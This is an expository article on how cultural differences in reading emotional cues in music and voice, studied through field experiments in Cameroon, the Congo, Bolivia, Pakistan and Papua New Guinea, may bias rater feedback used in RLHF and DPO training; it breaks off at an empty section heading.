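# Cultural differences in reading emotion in AI outputs, and their effect on feedback data

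## How do people's readings of emotion become training data?

Chatbots, synthetic voices and music generators produce outputs that people hear or read as warm, sad, sincere or overdone. Developers pay people, usually called raters, to judge these outputs, and then train their models on the judgements. Raters use some cues that people in very different cultures link to the same emotion, and others whose emotional meaning is learned through exposure to a particular culture's music, speech or writing. When raters rely on learned cues, a model trained on their judgements may reproduce one group's interpretation of emotion for users who interpret those cues differently.

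### One score sheet, three explanations

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot that her father died on Sunday. The developer samples two replies. One is effusive, with several sentences of heartbreak and love and with exclamation marks. The other is restrained, offering condolences in a single sentence and then help with the funeral arrangements. Two raters, Rosa and Helen, score the quality of both replies from 1 to 7. Rosa gives the effusive reply a 7 and the restrained one a 5. Helen gives each of them a 4. By these scores, Rosa prefers the effusive reply and Helen has no preference.

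The two women may perceive different emotion in the same words. Rosa finds real sympathy in the effusive reply, while Helen finds it gushing and insincere, which to her is no better than curt. That would be a reading difference. Or both may perceive the same strong sympathy, but Helen thinks so much of it is out of place from a stranger or a machine. That would be a norm difference. Helen may also agree that the effusive reply is somewhat better but keep to the middle of any scale, where seven points are too coarse to show a small gap. That would be a scale-use difference.

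All these cases produce the same scores, but they need different remedies. For a reading difference, the developer has to find the cue that the two raters weigh differently and reword the reply for the reader in question. Rewording cannot resolve a norm difference, because Helen already understands the reply. Instead, somebody has to decide whose norm the model should follow, and with which users. For a scale-use difference, the developer has to correct the statistics but does not need to change the model.

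A forced choice between the replies would remove much of the scale problem, since a rater who uses only a narrow part of the scale still puts the replies in the same order. But it would not show whether raters disagree about which emotion a reply expresses or about whether that emotion is welcome. To tell these apart, the developer would have to ask about each separately.

In *What constitutes a compassionate response?*, Koopman-Holm, Bruchmann and colleagues (2021) asked 152 Americans and 315 Germans how comforting they would find various sympathy cards. Americans found cards with negative content, such as the pain of a death, less comforting than Germans did, and cards with positive content more comforting. Hardly anyone would mistake a card about pain for a cheerful one, so this looks like a difference in norms. But participants rated comfort, not the emotion on the card, so they may also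 have read the emotion somewhat differently.

The same word on a rating form can mean different things to people from different cultures. Hernandez, Llerena and colleagues (2025), in *Compassion in Mexico and the United States*, asked students in both countries to describe the most compassionate response to someone who has just lost a loved one. About 16% of the Mexican answers mentioned sharing the mourner's feelings or experience, compared with 3% of the American ones. Expressions of love and kindness appeared in around 40% of answers in each group. The samples were small (55 and 59 people), but Mexican and American raters may interpret "more compassionate" slightly differently when choosing between replies.

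The evidence on how people use rating scales comes from surveys. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, point out that respondents in two countries can differ in average feeling but both tick 6 on a nine-point scale, or have the same average feeling but tick 6 and 8. They then re-analysed a 45-country data set in which self-reported experiences of love appeared to rise with economic and social development and then fall. Once they allowed for national differences in the tendency to choose extreme answers, the coefficient for that curve shrank from −0.29 to −0.14, and its credible interval included zero. *Clusters of cultures* (2016) cites a finding that agreeing with statements regardless of their content is more common in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England.

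A simple correction, which Hernandez and colleagues applied to their questionnaire on emotions, is to subtract each person's own average from each of that person's answers. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a fuller one, the many-facet Rasch model, on ratings of hate speech by people and by language models. For any two neighbouring answers on a scale, it sets

log(odds of the higher answer) = θ − δ − α − τ

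where θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ the difficulty of the question, α the severity of the rater and τ the threshold between the two answers. Fitting the model to many ratings yields an estimate of θ separate from α. Their subject is not culture, but the method would carry over to ratings of warmth. It has a limit that matters here. If Helen has scored nothing but effusive replies, neither correction can distinguish her habit of ticking low from her low opinion of effusiveness, and a developer who applies it will delete a real norm difference along with the noise.

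### What a rater perceives

Helen might recognise the sympathy in the effusive reply and feel only irritation. Perceived emotion is what a listener or reader thinks an output expresses, and felt emotion is what they feel themselves. The two usually go together in daily life, but *The Emotion-to-Music Mapping Atlas (EMMA)* (2024), which describes a database of emotionally evocative music, notes that they often differ in the arts, where people enjoy music that they perceive as fearful or sad. Schubert (2013), in *Emotion felt by the listener and expressed by the music*, tabulated 16 published comparisons and found that listeners frequently rated felt emotion the same as or lower than expressed emotion. In *Sad music induces pleasant emotion* (2013), listeners to sad music felt less tragic emotion than they perceived, but more romantic and cheerful emotion. A rater asked "which reply is better?"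 can judge by perceived or felt emotion, and the answer does not show which they used.

Researchers often place emotions on two scales, valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated or intense it is). Li, Olsen and Thompson (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Biases of Emotion Perception in Music*, chose one emotion for each combination: happiness (pleasant, high arousal), calmness (pleasant, low arousal), agitation (unpleasant, high arousal) and sadness (unpleasant, low arousal). The two condolence replies probably differ more in arousal than in valence. In speech, much of the difference would be in the prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality of an utterance. A synthetic voice can deliver the same restrained sentence slowly and softly, or as brightly as an airline announcement.

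### The lens model

The standard account of how a perceiver gets from such features to an emotion goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who worked mainly on vision. As *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* (2015) summarises it, people cannot observe a distant object directly and must infer it from several uncertain cues, which fan out from the object and converge in a single judgement, like light through a lens. *Cue Utilization in Communication of Emotion in Music Performance* (Juslin, 2000) applies this model to music. The performer encodes an intended emotion in cues such as tempo and loudness, and the listener weighs the same cues to judge the emotion.

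No cue is reliable alone. *Emotional expression in music* (2013) gives the example of a fast tempo, which can accompany fear as well as happiness, though Juslin's own performers tended to play fear slowly. But the cues overlap, so a listener who misses or misjudges one can often use another.

Juslin asked three professional guitarists to play three melodies so that they sounded happy, sad, angry and fearful, twice each, which gave 72 performances. Thirty university students rated every performance for all four emotions, and Juslin measured five cues: tempo, loudness, the share of high frequencies, how smoothly the notes joined, and how much that smoothness varied. The correlation between intended and judged emotion, which he calls achievement, ran from 0.74 for sadness to 0.95 for anger. An equation from the study of human judgement splits achievement into parts:

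rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₑ measures how consistently the performers used the five cues, and Rₛ how consistently the listeners did. G, or matching, is the agreement between the two sets of cue weights once inconsistency is set aside. The second term covers what a weighted sum of the five cues leaves out, and C is the correlation between the performers' and listeners' leftover parts. For anger, the first term is 0.99 × 0.81 × 0.76, or about 0.61, and the second is about 0.34, so more than a third of the success with anger came from something other than a weighted sum of the measured cues.

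Sadness is the more instructive case because performers and listeners weighted the cues differently. The guitarists conveyed it mainly through smoothly joined notes (a weight of 0.85). Listeners gave smoothness a weight of only 0.28 and relied more than the performers did on slow tempo. Matching fell to 0.89, yet achievement was still 0.74, since a sad performance was usually slow and quiet as well as smooth. In these terms, two groups read emotion differently when they give cues different weights, and the difference can stay hidden as long as the cues indicate the same emotion. We cannot tell from Juslin's study how large such differences are between cultures, because the listeners were a fairly uniform group. They took their instructions in Swedish, and 24 of the 30 had musical training.

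*Music Communicates Affects, Not Basic Emotions* (2018) challenges the four labels by disputing that music expresses discrete emotions at all. It treats the emotion as something the listener attributes to the music. The objection also applies to rating forms, because a listener given only four scales will report some mixture of those four emotions. It does not refute the idea that cues are imperfect and overlap.

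The left-hand side of the lens is different for an AI output. Juslin knew what his guitarists intended because he had told them which emotions to express. A chatbot that writes condolences has no assigned emotion unless a prompt specifies one ("write a sad song"), and whether it has any emotion to express is a separate, disputed question. People can still read its output as emotional because the cues are in the text or sound. Without a known intention, though, a researcher cannot calculate achievement, only how far readers agree with each other. Software that scores text for emotion does not supply the missing intention. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use such tools as indicators of a response's observable properties, not as evidence of an inner state.

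### From a comparison to a changed model

Preference training starts from a model that the developer has already tuned on example prompts and replies. The developer gives it a prompt, such as the message about the father's death, and samples two or more replies for raters to compare. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives a reply to a prompt a numerical score that is higher for the kinds of reply raters preferred. Then the developer adjusts the original model so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

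The penalty exists because the reward model is only an approximation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite synthetic experiments by Gao and colleagues in which a larger model stood in for the true preference. The reward model's score kept rising after the larger model's scores for the outputs had begun to fall.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Training makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one, again using the starting model as the reference.

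Either route preserves very little of Rosa's and Helen's judgement. The preference data that outsiders can analyse typically contain the prompt, the replies and a label showing which reply was preferred, often with a time stamp, but they may not identify the rater. The usual method treats disagreement between raters as noise around one underlying preference, which averages out with enough labels.

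Averaging labels works when raters err in different directions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that if some fraction of the labels leans the same way, the average shifts, and collecting more labels of the same kind does not correct it. Their hypothesis concerns raters under psychological strain, has no measurements behind it yet, and includes culture only as a possible influence. But the arithmetic is the same whatever causes the lean. If most raters read effusive condolences as Rosa does, the reward model will tend to score them highly, and the trained model will produce more of them for everyone, including Helen.

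### What "culture" stands for

Each of these studies sorts people by a proxy for culture that is easier to record. Ulitzsch and colleagues group survey answers by country. Hernandez and colleagues come closer to capturing upbringing by requiring participants to have been born and raised in Mexico or the United States, but they recruited at one university in each country. The Mexican students were older and reported lower incomes, though statistically controlling for both left the results unchanged. They also answered in Spanish, while the Americans answered in English, so a gap between the two groups could partly reflect the difference between *compasiva* and "compassionate".

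Li and colleagues' "Western" listeners were 100 people from the UK, the United States, New Zealand and Australia who identified as White and had little or no exposure to Chinese music. By these criteria, a violinist of Chinese descent who grew up in Leeds with Western classical music would not count as Western, even though the theory of learned cues is about exposure to a musical tradition.

Country, language, ethnicity and exposure overlap but are not interchangeable. Mourning customs can vary within a country, and people in many countries may share a language. Ethnic identity does not determine what music a person grew up with, and exposure can change in adulthood. Exposure can also vary considerably within a seemingly uniform group, or be lower than the group's label suggests. On a seven-point scale, Li and colleagues' listeners rated their familiarity with Western classical violin music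 at 3.34 on average, below the midpoint, compared with 2.25 for the Chinese music. The study's findings about "Western listeners" describe people who met its entry criteria, and applying them to a rater in Lagos who grew up on American pop and rates in English would be a guess.

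## Which emotional cues in music are shared across cultures, and which are learned?

If people learn some emotional cues through exposure, those without that exposure should miss those cues but still pick up the rest. Music is a good way to test this because researchers can change one feature of a melody without changing the others, and because a few communities still hear very little Western music. Much of this research starts from a model that the psychologists Laura-Lee Balkwill and William Forde Thompson published in 1999, after asking Western listeners to identify the emotion in Hindustani ragas.

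### The cue-redundancy model

Balkwill and Thompson divide cues into two kinds. Psychophysical cues, such as tempo, loudness and timbre, are properties of sound that anyone with normal hearing can pick up. Culture-specific cues, such as a particular scale, have emotional meaning only for people who know the tradition. Their model is called the cue-redundancy model because musicians tend to use both kinds at once. For example, a sad raga may be slow and use a scale that Indian listeners associate with sadness, so a listener from Toronto who doesn't know the scale can judge the emotion by tempo alone. Heng and McAdams (2024) explain in *The function of timbre in the perception of affective intentions* that listeners who know the tradition should still do better, because they can use both kinds of cue.

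In terms of the lens model, outsiders and insiders weight psychophysical cues similarly, but outsiders give culture-specific cues a weight near zero. So if a researcher holds tempo, loudness and timbre constant and varies only a learned cue, outsiders should do no better than chance at recognizing the emotion. Few experiments have tested this.

Field studies can show that a cue is shared across cultures, but they rarely show why, and a shared cue need not be innate. Milne, Smit and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence for a universal association of auditory roughness with musical stability*, point out that people everywhere grow up hearing speech, whose vowels have a regular harmonic spectrum. A taste for sounds with such a spectrum could therefore be both learned and universal.

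The best-known support for the model is *Universal recognition of three basic emotions in music* (Fritz, Jentschke and colleagues, 2009), which tested Mafa people from the mountains of northern Cameroon who did not know Western music. They heard short piano pieces composed to sound happy, sad or scared, and matched each piece to one of three photographs of faces. For all three emotions, they chose the right face more often than the one time in three expected from guessing.

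The Mafa also classified most of the pieces in a major key as happy and most of those in a minor key as scared, as Western listeners did. This doesn't establish that major and minor are shared cues, because tempo, note density and other features changed along with the key, as Athanasopoulos, Eerola and colleagues (2021) object in *Harmonic organisation conveys both universal and culture-specific cues for emotional expression*. A Mafa listener who paid attention only to tempo might have given the same answers. The experiment supports the claim that outsiders can recognise emotion in unfamiliar music, but we need studies that separate the cues to find out which ones they use.

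### Tempo, loudness and timbre

Egermann, Fernando and colleagues (2015), in *Music induces universal emotion-related psychophysiological responses*, compared 40 Mbenzélé people in the Congolese rainforest with 40 Canadian musicians. They chose musicians because all Mbenzélé take part in making music. Everyone heard 11 Western instrumental excerpts and eight Mbenzélé vocal pieces. As they listened, they rated valence and arousal by moving a finger along the two axes of a small screen. Sensors recorded their heart rate, breathing and skin conductance, which rises with arousal.

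The Mbenzélé gave higher arousal ratings to the Western pieces that the Canadians found more arousing, and both groups breathed faster and showed higher skin conductance during these pieces. But the Canadians' ratings of valence, or how pleasant a piece made them feel, did not predict the Mbenzélé ratings.

The two groups disagreed even about arousal when they rated the Mbenzélé music. The Canadians tended to give lower arousal ratings to the pieces that the Mbenzélé found more arousing. One reason may be that most acoustic features varied less in these pieces than in the Western ones, so the Canadians had fewer shared cues. The Mbenzélé also rated nearly all of their own pieces as pleasant and arousing, which left little variation for the Canadians to match.

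Tempo was the only acoustic feature that raised arousal ratings among both the Canadians and the Mbenzélé. Loudness is harder to assess because the louder excerpts were also rougher, and the analysis combined the two. Together they raised the Canadians' arousal ratings, but among the Mbenzélé they raised only skin conductance. Loudness seems likely to be a shared cue to arousal, but this study provides weaker evidence for it than for tempo. None of the acoustic features predicted how pleasant the Mbenzélé found the music.

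These ratings measured felt emotion, and ratings of perceived emotion might have shown a different pattern. The researchers also asked some Mbenzélé listeners what the Western music expressed. The listeners praised it but answered, "I don't know, it's your music, you should know."

Studies of children also suggest that they respond to tempo before mode. In most experiments reviewed in *Music Communicates Affects, Not Basic Emotions*, children begin to tell happy from sad music at around four or five, when they rely on tempo. They become sensitive to the difference between major and minor modes between six and eight. We would expect this delay if sensitivity to mode is learned, but an ability can also appear late because it takes time to mature.

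Heng and McAdams studied how listeners judge emotion from timbre, the quality that distinguishes a flute from a violin playing the same note. They tested 90 people in Singapore: 30 musicians trained in Chinese music, 30 trained in Western classical music and 30 non-musicians. Six professionals recorded one melody on Chinese and Western instruments, playing it to convey each combination of high or low arousal with positive or negative valence. The three groups used many of the same acoustic features to judge arousal, but for valence, the Western-trained musicians and the non-musicians shared more features with each other than with the Chinese-trained musicians. All the listeners lived in one city and had grown up around both kinds of music, so the difference probably comes from training more than from language or nationality.

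Li and colleagues also looked for shared and learned cues by measuring 20 acoustic features of their Western violin and Chinese *erhu* (two-stringed fiddle) excerpts. Features of timbre predicted how accurately listeners recognised sadness and calmness in both traditions, while loudness mattered only for the Chinese music. A sceptical statistician might give these results little weight, because selecting from 20 features to explain scores for only 24 excerpts per tradition can easily fit noise. Possible signs of this are that one model accounted for 94% of the variance and that, in another, a faster tempo made sad Western pieces easier to recognise as sad. The listeners were also all Western, so the results show which features one group used in two kinds of music but not whether different groups use the same features.

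### Roughness and consonance

Western listeners find some combinations of notes pleasant and settled (consonant) and others harsh or tense (dissonant). Two physical properties contribute to this difference. Roughness is the rapid beating that occurs when two frequencies are too close for the ear to separate. Harmonicity is how closely the combined frequencies resemble those of a single pitched sound, such as a sung vowel. Consonant chords tend to have little roughness and high harmonicity.

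In *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception* (2016), McDermott, Schultz and colleagues played consonant and dissonant chords to the Tsimane', a people of the Bolivian Amazon with little exposure to Western music. The Tsimane' rated the two kinds of chord as equally pleasant, while people in Bolivian towns and cities preferred the consonant ones. The preference for consonance therefore varied with exposure to Western music, even within one country.

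A later experiment, *Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations*, reproduced the result with 31 Tsimane' and 28 listeners in Boston. The Bostonians preferred consonant intervals by 1.21 standard deviations when the notes were synthetic and by 0.65 when they were sung. For the Tsimane', the figures were 0.10 and 0.02, neither distinguishable from zero. Yet the two groups made similar judgements about which pairs of notes blended into one sound. The Tsimane' evidently hear the difference that consonance is based on, but do not find consonant intervals more pleasant.

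According to *Simultaneous Consonance in Music Perception and Composition*, a review of the field, the Tsimane' did share the Western aversion to roughness. The review adds that they could perceive harmonicity but had no preference for it. Evidence from Western listeners also suggests that the liking for harmonicity is learned. *Is Harmonicity a Misnomer for Cultural Familiarity in Consonance Preferences?* cites a finding that harmonicity matters more to musically sophisticated listeners than to others, while roughness affects both groups about equally. McPherson (2025) notes that the preference for consonance grows from childhood to adulthood and with musical experience.

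Milne and colleagues asked listeners in Papua New Guinean villages and in Sydney which of two chord sequences sounded "finished". They suspected that asking about pleasantness was a mistake, because people can agree that a chord is tense but differ on whether they enjoy tension. In all five groups of listeners, including villagers with minimal exposure to harmony, people were less likely to choose a sequence if it ended on a rougher chord. The effect was several times larger for musicians in Sydney than for the villagers. Harmonicity had a clear effect only among the Sydney musicians. The study shows that people with very different musical backgrounds respond to roughness in the same direction, but it does not show how rough music makes them feel, because "finished" is not an emotion.

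Listeners from different cultures can agree that roughness makes music sound more energetic and dominant but disagree about whether it makes music more pleasant. Athanasopoulos and colleagues played two melodies to 34 Kalash people from north-west Pakistan, 34 of their Kho neighbours and 101 people in the UK. They played each melody unaccompanied and in eight harmonisations, from Bach chorale and jazz to a style that the Kalash use in their own rituals, keeping the tempo, timbre and register roughly constant. All three groups rated rougher versions as more energetic and more dominant, although the correlations were modest. UK and Kho listeners also rated rougher versions as slightly less pleasant, while the Kalash rated them as more pleasant.

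The difference was greatest for harmonies built on the whole-tone scale, which the researchers had expected to be unfamiliar to everyone. The average valence rating was 2.13 in the UK and 2.25 among the Kho, but 4.01 among the Kalash. Some Kalash ritual music uses dense clusters of neighbouring notes, and the researchers attribute the Kalash ratings to familiarity with such sounds. Singers in parts of the Balkans, the Baltic region and Papua New Guinea also produce beating deliberately. Most plausibly, roughness is a shared cue to arousal, and its valence depends on the music people know. *Culture influences conscious appraisal of, but not automatic aversion to, acoustically rough musical intervals* similarly distinguishes a fast reaction shared across cultures from a considered judgement that varies between them.

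### Major and minor

The most familiar emotional convention in Western music links major with happiness and minor with sadness. In the same experiment in Pakistan, UK listeners gave the major versions of the Bach and jazz harmonisations an average valence rating of 3.33, against 2.89 for the minor ones. The Kho rated them almost equally, at 3.02 and 3.01. The Kalash rated the minor versions slightly higher, at 2.83 against 2.65, but the difference was not significant. With tempo and the other shared cues held constant, the effect of mode disappeared among the Kho and Kalash, as the cue-redundancy model predicts for a learned cue.

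A conventional significance test can produce such a null result because there is no effect or because the sample is too small. The researchers had fewer Kho and Kalash participants than the 37 per group that their own calculation called for. In *Emotional responses in Papua New Guinea show negligible evidence*, Smit, Milne and colleagues (2022) used Bayesian methods to deal with this problem. These methods estimate how probable different effect sizes are, including sizes close to zero.

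The study took place in the Uruwa valley, a cloud-forest region that outsiders can reach only by small plane. Traditional songs there have a single melodic line without chords, but missionaries brought hymns, which some villagers hear more often than others. Seventh-day Adventists sing from a hymnal in which 86% of the chords are major. Lutherans sing to guitars or ukuleles, and 92% of the chords in their hymns are major. A third group has had only sporadic contact with Western-like music for at least seven years. It includes people who do not go to church and Lutherans in two villages without a usable Lutheran church, one church having been demolished in 2011.

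The researchers tested 170 villagers, and then 60 non-musicians and 19 musicians in Sydney. Participants heard 12 pairs of cadences, short chord sequences that establish a key. After each pair, the villagers answered a question in Nungon, the local language, that translates as "When you hear which tune, are you happy?" The researchers varied the keys to separate the effect of major and minor from that of pitch height. The tempo did not differ, so participants could not use it as a cue.

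The results are in log-odds. If P is the probability of a choice, its log-odds are ln(P/(1 − P)), which is zero at 50%. The published estimate, β, compares two kinds of trial: those in which the major cadence came second and those in which it came first. In both, it concerns the log-odds of choosing the second cadence. If listeners have no general leaning towards the first or second, half of β belongs to each kind of trial, and

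P(choosing major) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β/2))

For the Sydney non-musicians, β is 3.47, so the exponent is −1.735 and P is about 85%. Leaving out the division by two would give 97%, which is too high.

| Group | Effect of major over minor (log-odds) | 90% interval | Probability of choosing major | The interval as probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uruwa, minimal exposure | −0.14 | −1.19 to 0.91 | 48% | 36% to 61% |
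| Uruwa, Lutheran | 0.90 | −0.01 to 1.84 | 61% | 50% to 72% |
| Uruwa, Adventist | 1.06 | 0.59 to 1.54 | 63% | 57% to 68% |
| Sydney, non-musicians | 3.47 | 2.71 to 4.31 | 85% | 79% to 90% |
| Sydney, musicians | 8.96 | 6.08 to 12.64 | 99% | 95% to over 99% |

The probabilities are converted from the published estimates and describe a typical member of each group. They rise with exposure, from about 50% to nearly 100%.

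The first row does not establish that people without exposure hear no difference, because its interval runs up to 0.91, about the size of the Lutheran effect. The data are as compatible with a person choosing major 61% of the time as with one choosing it 36% of the time. Smit and colleagues counted any effect between −0.18 and 0.18 (within about two percentage points of 50%) as practically zero, and found only a 23% probability that the true effect lies in that range. The group was also small (22 people in Milne and colleagues' analysis of the same villagers), and not all the pairs contrasted major with minor.

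For the same reason, the gap between this group and the churchgoers is less certain than it looks from the averages. If we treat the estimates as independent and roughly normal, there is about a 96% chance that the Adventist effect is larger than the minimal-exposure one, and about an 89% chance that the Lutheran effect is. The data do exclude a universal effect close to the size found in Sydney, where even the lower limit for non-musicians is 2.71. There may be a slight inborn bias towards major, but most of the effect in Sydney listeners must come from something else.

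Smit and colleagues suggest that the effect has two sources, familiarity and association. People often prefer sounds they have heard many times, and they also learn associations, as when films pair major chords with weddings and minor ones with funerals. The hymns give churchgoers plenty of familiarity but apparently little association, since the researchers found no link between cheerful words and major harmony in the Adventist hymnal. This would explain why the effect is much weaker in the churchgoers than in Sydney listeners, who have had both.

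Another possibility is that the unfamiliar task made the villagers' answers noisier, which would pull every estimate towards 50%. The researchers discarded answers that followed an obvious pattern, such as always choosing the first tune. Noise may well account for part of the gap between the valley and Sydney. Noise is a less convincing explanation of the minimal-exposure result, because this group was not simply guessing. In another part of the same session, they responded to roughness about as strongly as the churchgoers did.

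The same experiment also measured the effect of pitch height. Among Sydney non-musicians, raising the average pitch of the second cadence by one semitone increased the log-odds of choosing it as happier by 0.91, which would raise a 50% chance to about 71%. Among the Adventists the increase was 0.08, with a 90% probability that the effect was practically zero. With cadences and melodies combined, the probability of practically no effect in the minimal-exposure group was 78%. The evidence that people learn to hear higher pitch as happier is therefore stronger than the evidence about major and minor. However, it covers only differences of up to two semitones, and it concerns valence. In the Congo study, higher-pitched music increased skin conductance in both groups, so pitch height may be a shared cue to arousal as well as a learned cue to happiness.

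### What do listeners agree about?

Listeners from different cultures agree to some extent when they judge unfamiliar music, but researchers dispute what they are recognising. In *What does music express?*, Juslin argues that performers draw on a code that evolved for expressing a few basic emotions with the voice. He cites similarities between vocal and musical expression, the recognition of vocal emotions in traditional cultures, and the difficulty of training performers to express an emotion with a different pattern of cues. On this view, the Mafa recognised the emotions themselves: happiness, sadness and fear.

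*Music Communicates Affects, Not Basic Emotions* offers a simpler explanation. Happiness, sadness and fear each combine valence and arousal differently, so a listener who could perceive only valence and arousal would still choose the right face. To show that people recognise basic emotions, an experiment has to include emotions that are alike in both, such as anger and fear.

The closest study is by Petri Laukka and colleagues, in which Swedish, Indian and Japanese musicians created music to express 11 emotions and other states, and listeners from all three countries tried to identify them. The listeners were better at identifying anger, fear, happiness and sadness than states such as longing or solemnity, which favours Juslin's view. They also did better with their own culture's music than with unfamiliar traditions, an in-group advantage also found in studies of speech. But most of the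 Japanese listeners failed to recognise sadness in Japanese music, and listeners recognised happiness only in Western classical and Swedish folk music. When listeners made mistakes, they tended to choose an emotion with similar valence and arousal. The cues that distinguished such emotions from each other were mostly ones that exist only in music, such as mode.

The paper's own statistical argument is less persuasive. It used 1,243 pairings of a cue with an emotion, drawn from 135 studies of music and speech, to estimate how many underlying dimensions were needed to summarise them. For music, two dimensions captured 76% of the variation when emotions were sorted into the four combinations of valence and arousal, but only 61% when they were sorted into five basic emotions. This method always yields at most one dimension fewer than there are categories. Even if all dimensions were equally important,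 two would capture 67% of the variation with four categories and 50% with five. Most of the difference between the two results therefore comes from the number of categories.

The third position is that people share far more than either side accepts. Alan Cowen and colleagues (2020) found that listeners in the United States and China consistently distinguished at least 13 kinds of feeling that music evoked, including triumph and erotic desire. Putkinen, Rassouli and Nummenmaa (2026), in *Expressing emotions through music*, treat this as a challenge to the older finding that agreement declines as categories become finer. But the 2020 study concerned emotions listeners felt, rather than emotions they recognized in the music, and Chinese listeners today have often heard a good deal of Western music. Agreement between the two countries might reflect a common human response or exposure to the same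 films and pop songs.

In a review that is a fair guide to the current state of the field, Putkinen and colleagues conclude that agreement is strongest for basic emotions and tied to simple cues such as tempo and roughness, and that people learn the emotional meaning of major and minor from their culture. They report the 13 categories as an unresolved exception. The field studies suggest a qualification to both the review and the broad-affect view. Listeners in the Congo agreed about arousal but not valence, and listeners in Pakistan disagreed about whether rough harmonies were pleasant. It may therefore be too generous to describe both valence and arousal as shared, since the evidence for arousal is much stronger.

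In Li and colleagues' experiment, the size of the cultural difference depended on the emotion and on the measure used. Western listeners rated each excerpt for four emotions, and an answer counted as correct if the intended emotion received the highest rating. They recognised happiness more often in Western excerpts than in Chinese ones (63% vs 53%), and likewise sadness (67% vs 50%). They recognised agitation more often in Chinese excerpts (57% vs 45%). Recognition of calmness did not differ reliably.

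Listeners who choose one label more often than others score higher for that emotion even if they perceive it no better. When the researchers corrected for this, the advantage for sadness in Western music nearly disappeared (35% against 33%), but listeners still recognised happiness better in Western music and agitation better in Chinese music. The researchers suggest that unfamiliar music sounds agitated because it keeps violating listeners' expectations. This could greatly affect ratings of music from other traditions, but differences between the excerpts could also explain the results. In the pilot study, expert musicians rated the agitated Chinese excerpts as slightly more agitated than the Western ones (5.96 against 5.65 out of 7), and the happy and sad Western excerpts as slightly happier and sadder than the Chinese ones. Without Chinese listeners for comparison, we cannot separate the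 two explanations.

### Problems of method

Forced-choice tests make listeners look more alike than they are. Someone who hears "a harvest dance" in a piano piece will probably point to the happy face if the only other choices are a sad face and a frightened one. The agreement found with faces disappeared in a later study, *From Understanding to Appreciating Music Cross-Culturally*, in which German and Mafa listeners matched Western excerpts to words. The Mafa did no better than chance at choosing the words that Germans had associated most strongly with each piece. They seem to have favoured words connected with their own rituals, such as "bull". Mafa flute music normally belongs to a ritual, so the Mafa may find it odd to look for an emotion in it apart from an occasion.

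According to the British Psychological Society, the original Mafa study warned against calling music a universal language of emotion, because Mafa music conveys fewer emotions than Western music.

Translation creates further difficulties. The Nungon verb for being happy already means something close to "be very happy", so a scale from "slightly" to "extremely" would have made little sense. The villagers were also not used to rating scales, so Smit and colleagues had them choose between two tunes instead. They considered asking whether the person making the music was happy, which would have measured perceived emotion, but decided that the question could too easily be misunderstood. The question they chose is closer to measuring felt emotion. People in the valley usually describe a song's words as moving, and seldom say this of a wordless melody.

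In Pakistan, "arousal" was translated as something closer to "energy". Athanasopoulos and colleagues checked comprehension more thoroughly than most, by first having participants judge emotional speech in Urdu, which they all spoke, and then music from their own culture. They excluded three people who could not match their own music to the expected emotions. This makes it more likely that the remaining participants understood the scales, but it also excludes anyone who understood them and did not hear the music that way.

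Some learned cues come from listeners' ideas about a genre or culture rather than from the sound. Susino and Schubert (2020), in *Musical emotions in the absence of music*, gave written song lyrics to 276 people in Australia and Cuba and asked for the first emotion that came to mind. For some genres, the answer depended on the genre label. The same lines drew more pleasant and energetic emotions when people believed they came from heavy metal than from Japanese court music. A listener who recognises an excerpt as "Chinese" or "African" may likewise be responding partly to an idea of the culture, which acoustic measurements will not detect.

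Finally, people with no exposure to Western music are becoming hard to find. The Kho participants said they did not know any Western music, but they do hear some Urdu pop, which largely follows Western harmony. If anything, this strengthens the finding that they were indifferent to major and minor, because the contact they had did not teach them the convention. In comparisons of large countries, exposure can instead make a learned cue look universal. Athanasopoulos and colleagues describe a study in which Chinese listeners linked major to positive emotion and minor to negative, but how strongly they did so depended on how much Western music they had heard.

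A learned cue may cause no disagreement in preference data if all the raters have learned it. People who rate music online in Shanghai, Lagos and Sydney have probably all heard enough film scores to find a minor key sad, though none of these experiments tested such raters. Raters seem more likely to read a sound's emotion differently where a local tradition gives that sound a different valence, as Kalash ritual music appears to do for rough harmonies.

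Even there, a listener's culture is a poor guide to their individual judgement. Athanasopoulos and colleagues found that the spread of ratings within groups was 36% to 40% of the mean rating, while the spread between the groups' averages was 1% to 8%. Averages always vary less than individual ratings, but this gap was large. The only exception was the valence of the whole-tone harmonies, where ratings varied as much between groups as within them.

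## Which emotional cues in the voice are shared across cultures, and which are learned?

Juslin argues that musicians borrow their emotional code from the voice. If so, people should recognise emotion in foreign voices at least as readily as in foreign music. *Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (Laukka and Elfenbein, 2021) combined 37 studies of prosody and of non-word sounds such as laughs, with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. Listeners identified a wide variety of emotions in foreign voices more often than they would have by guessing. They were more accurate with voices from their own culture, a difference called the in-group advantage.

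The more two cultures differed, the less accurately listeners judged emotion in each other's voices and the larger the in-group advantage became. Laukka and Elfenbein measured cultural difference with Hofstede's dimensions, a set of national scores for values such as individualism. But people in countries with similar scores often speak related languages and watch each other's films, so we can't tell from the correlation whether values, language or exposure is responsible.

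An older meta-analysis, *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (Elfenbein and Ambady, 2002), suggests that exposure matters. The in-group advantage was smaller between groups that had more contact, such as those living in the same nation or telephoning each other more. Members of majority groups were also worse at judging minorities than minorities were at judging them. We would expect this if people learn from practice, since members of a minority usually meet the majority every day. *Cultural in-group advantage* tested how African American, European American, African and European students judged American faces and voices. It also found that the advantage sometimes followed culture and less often race.

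### Dialect, effort, language or restraint?

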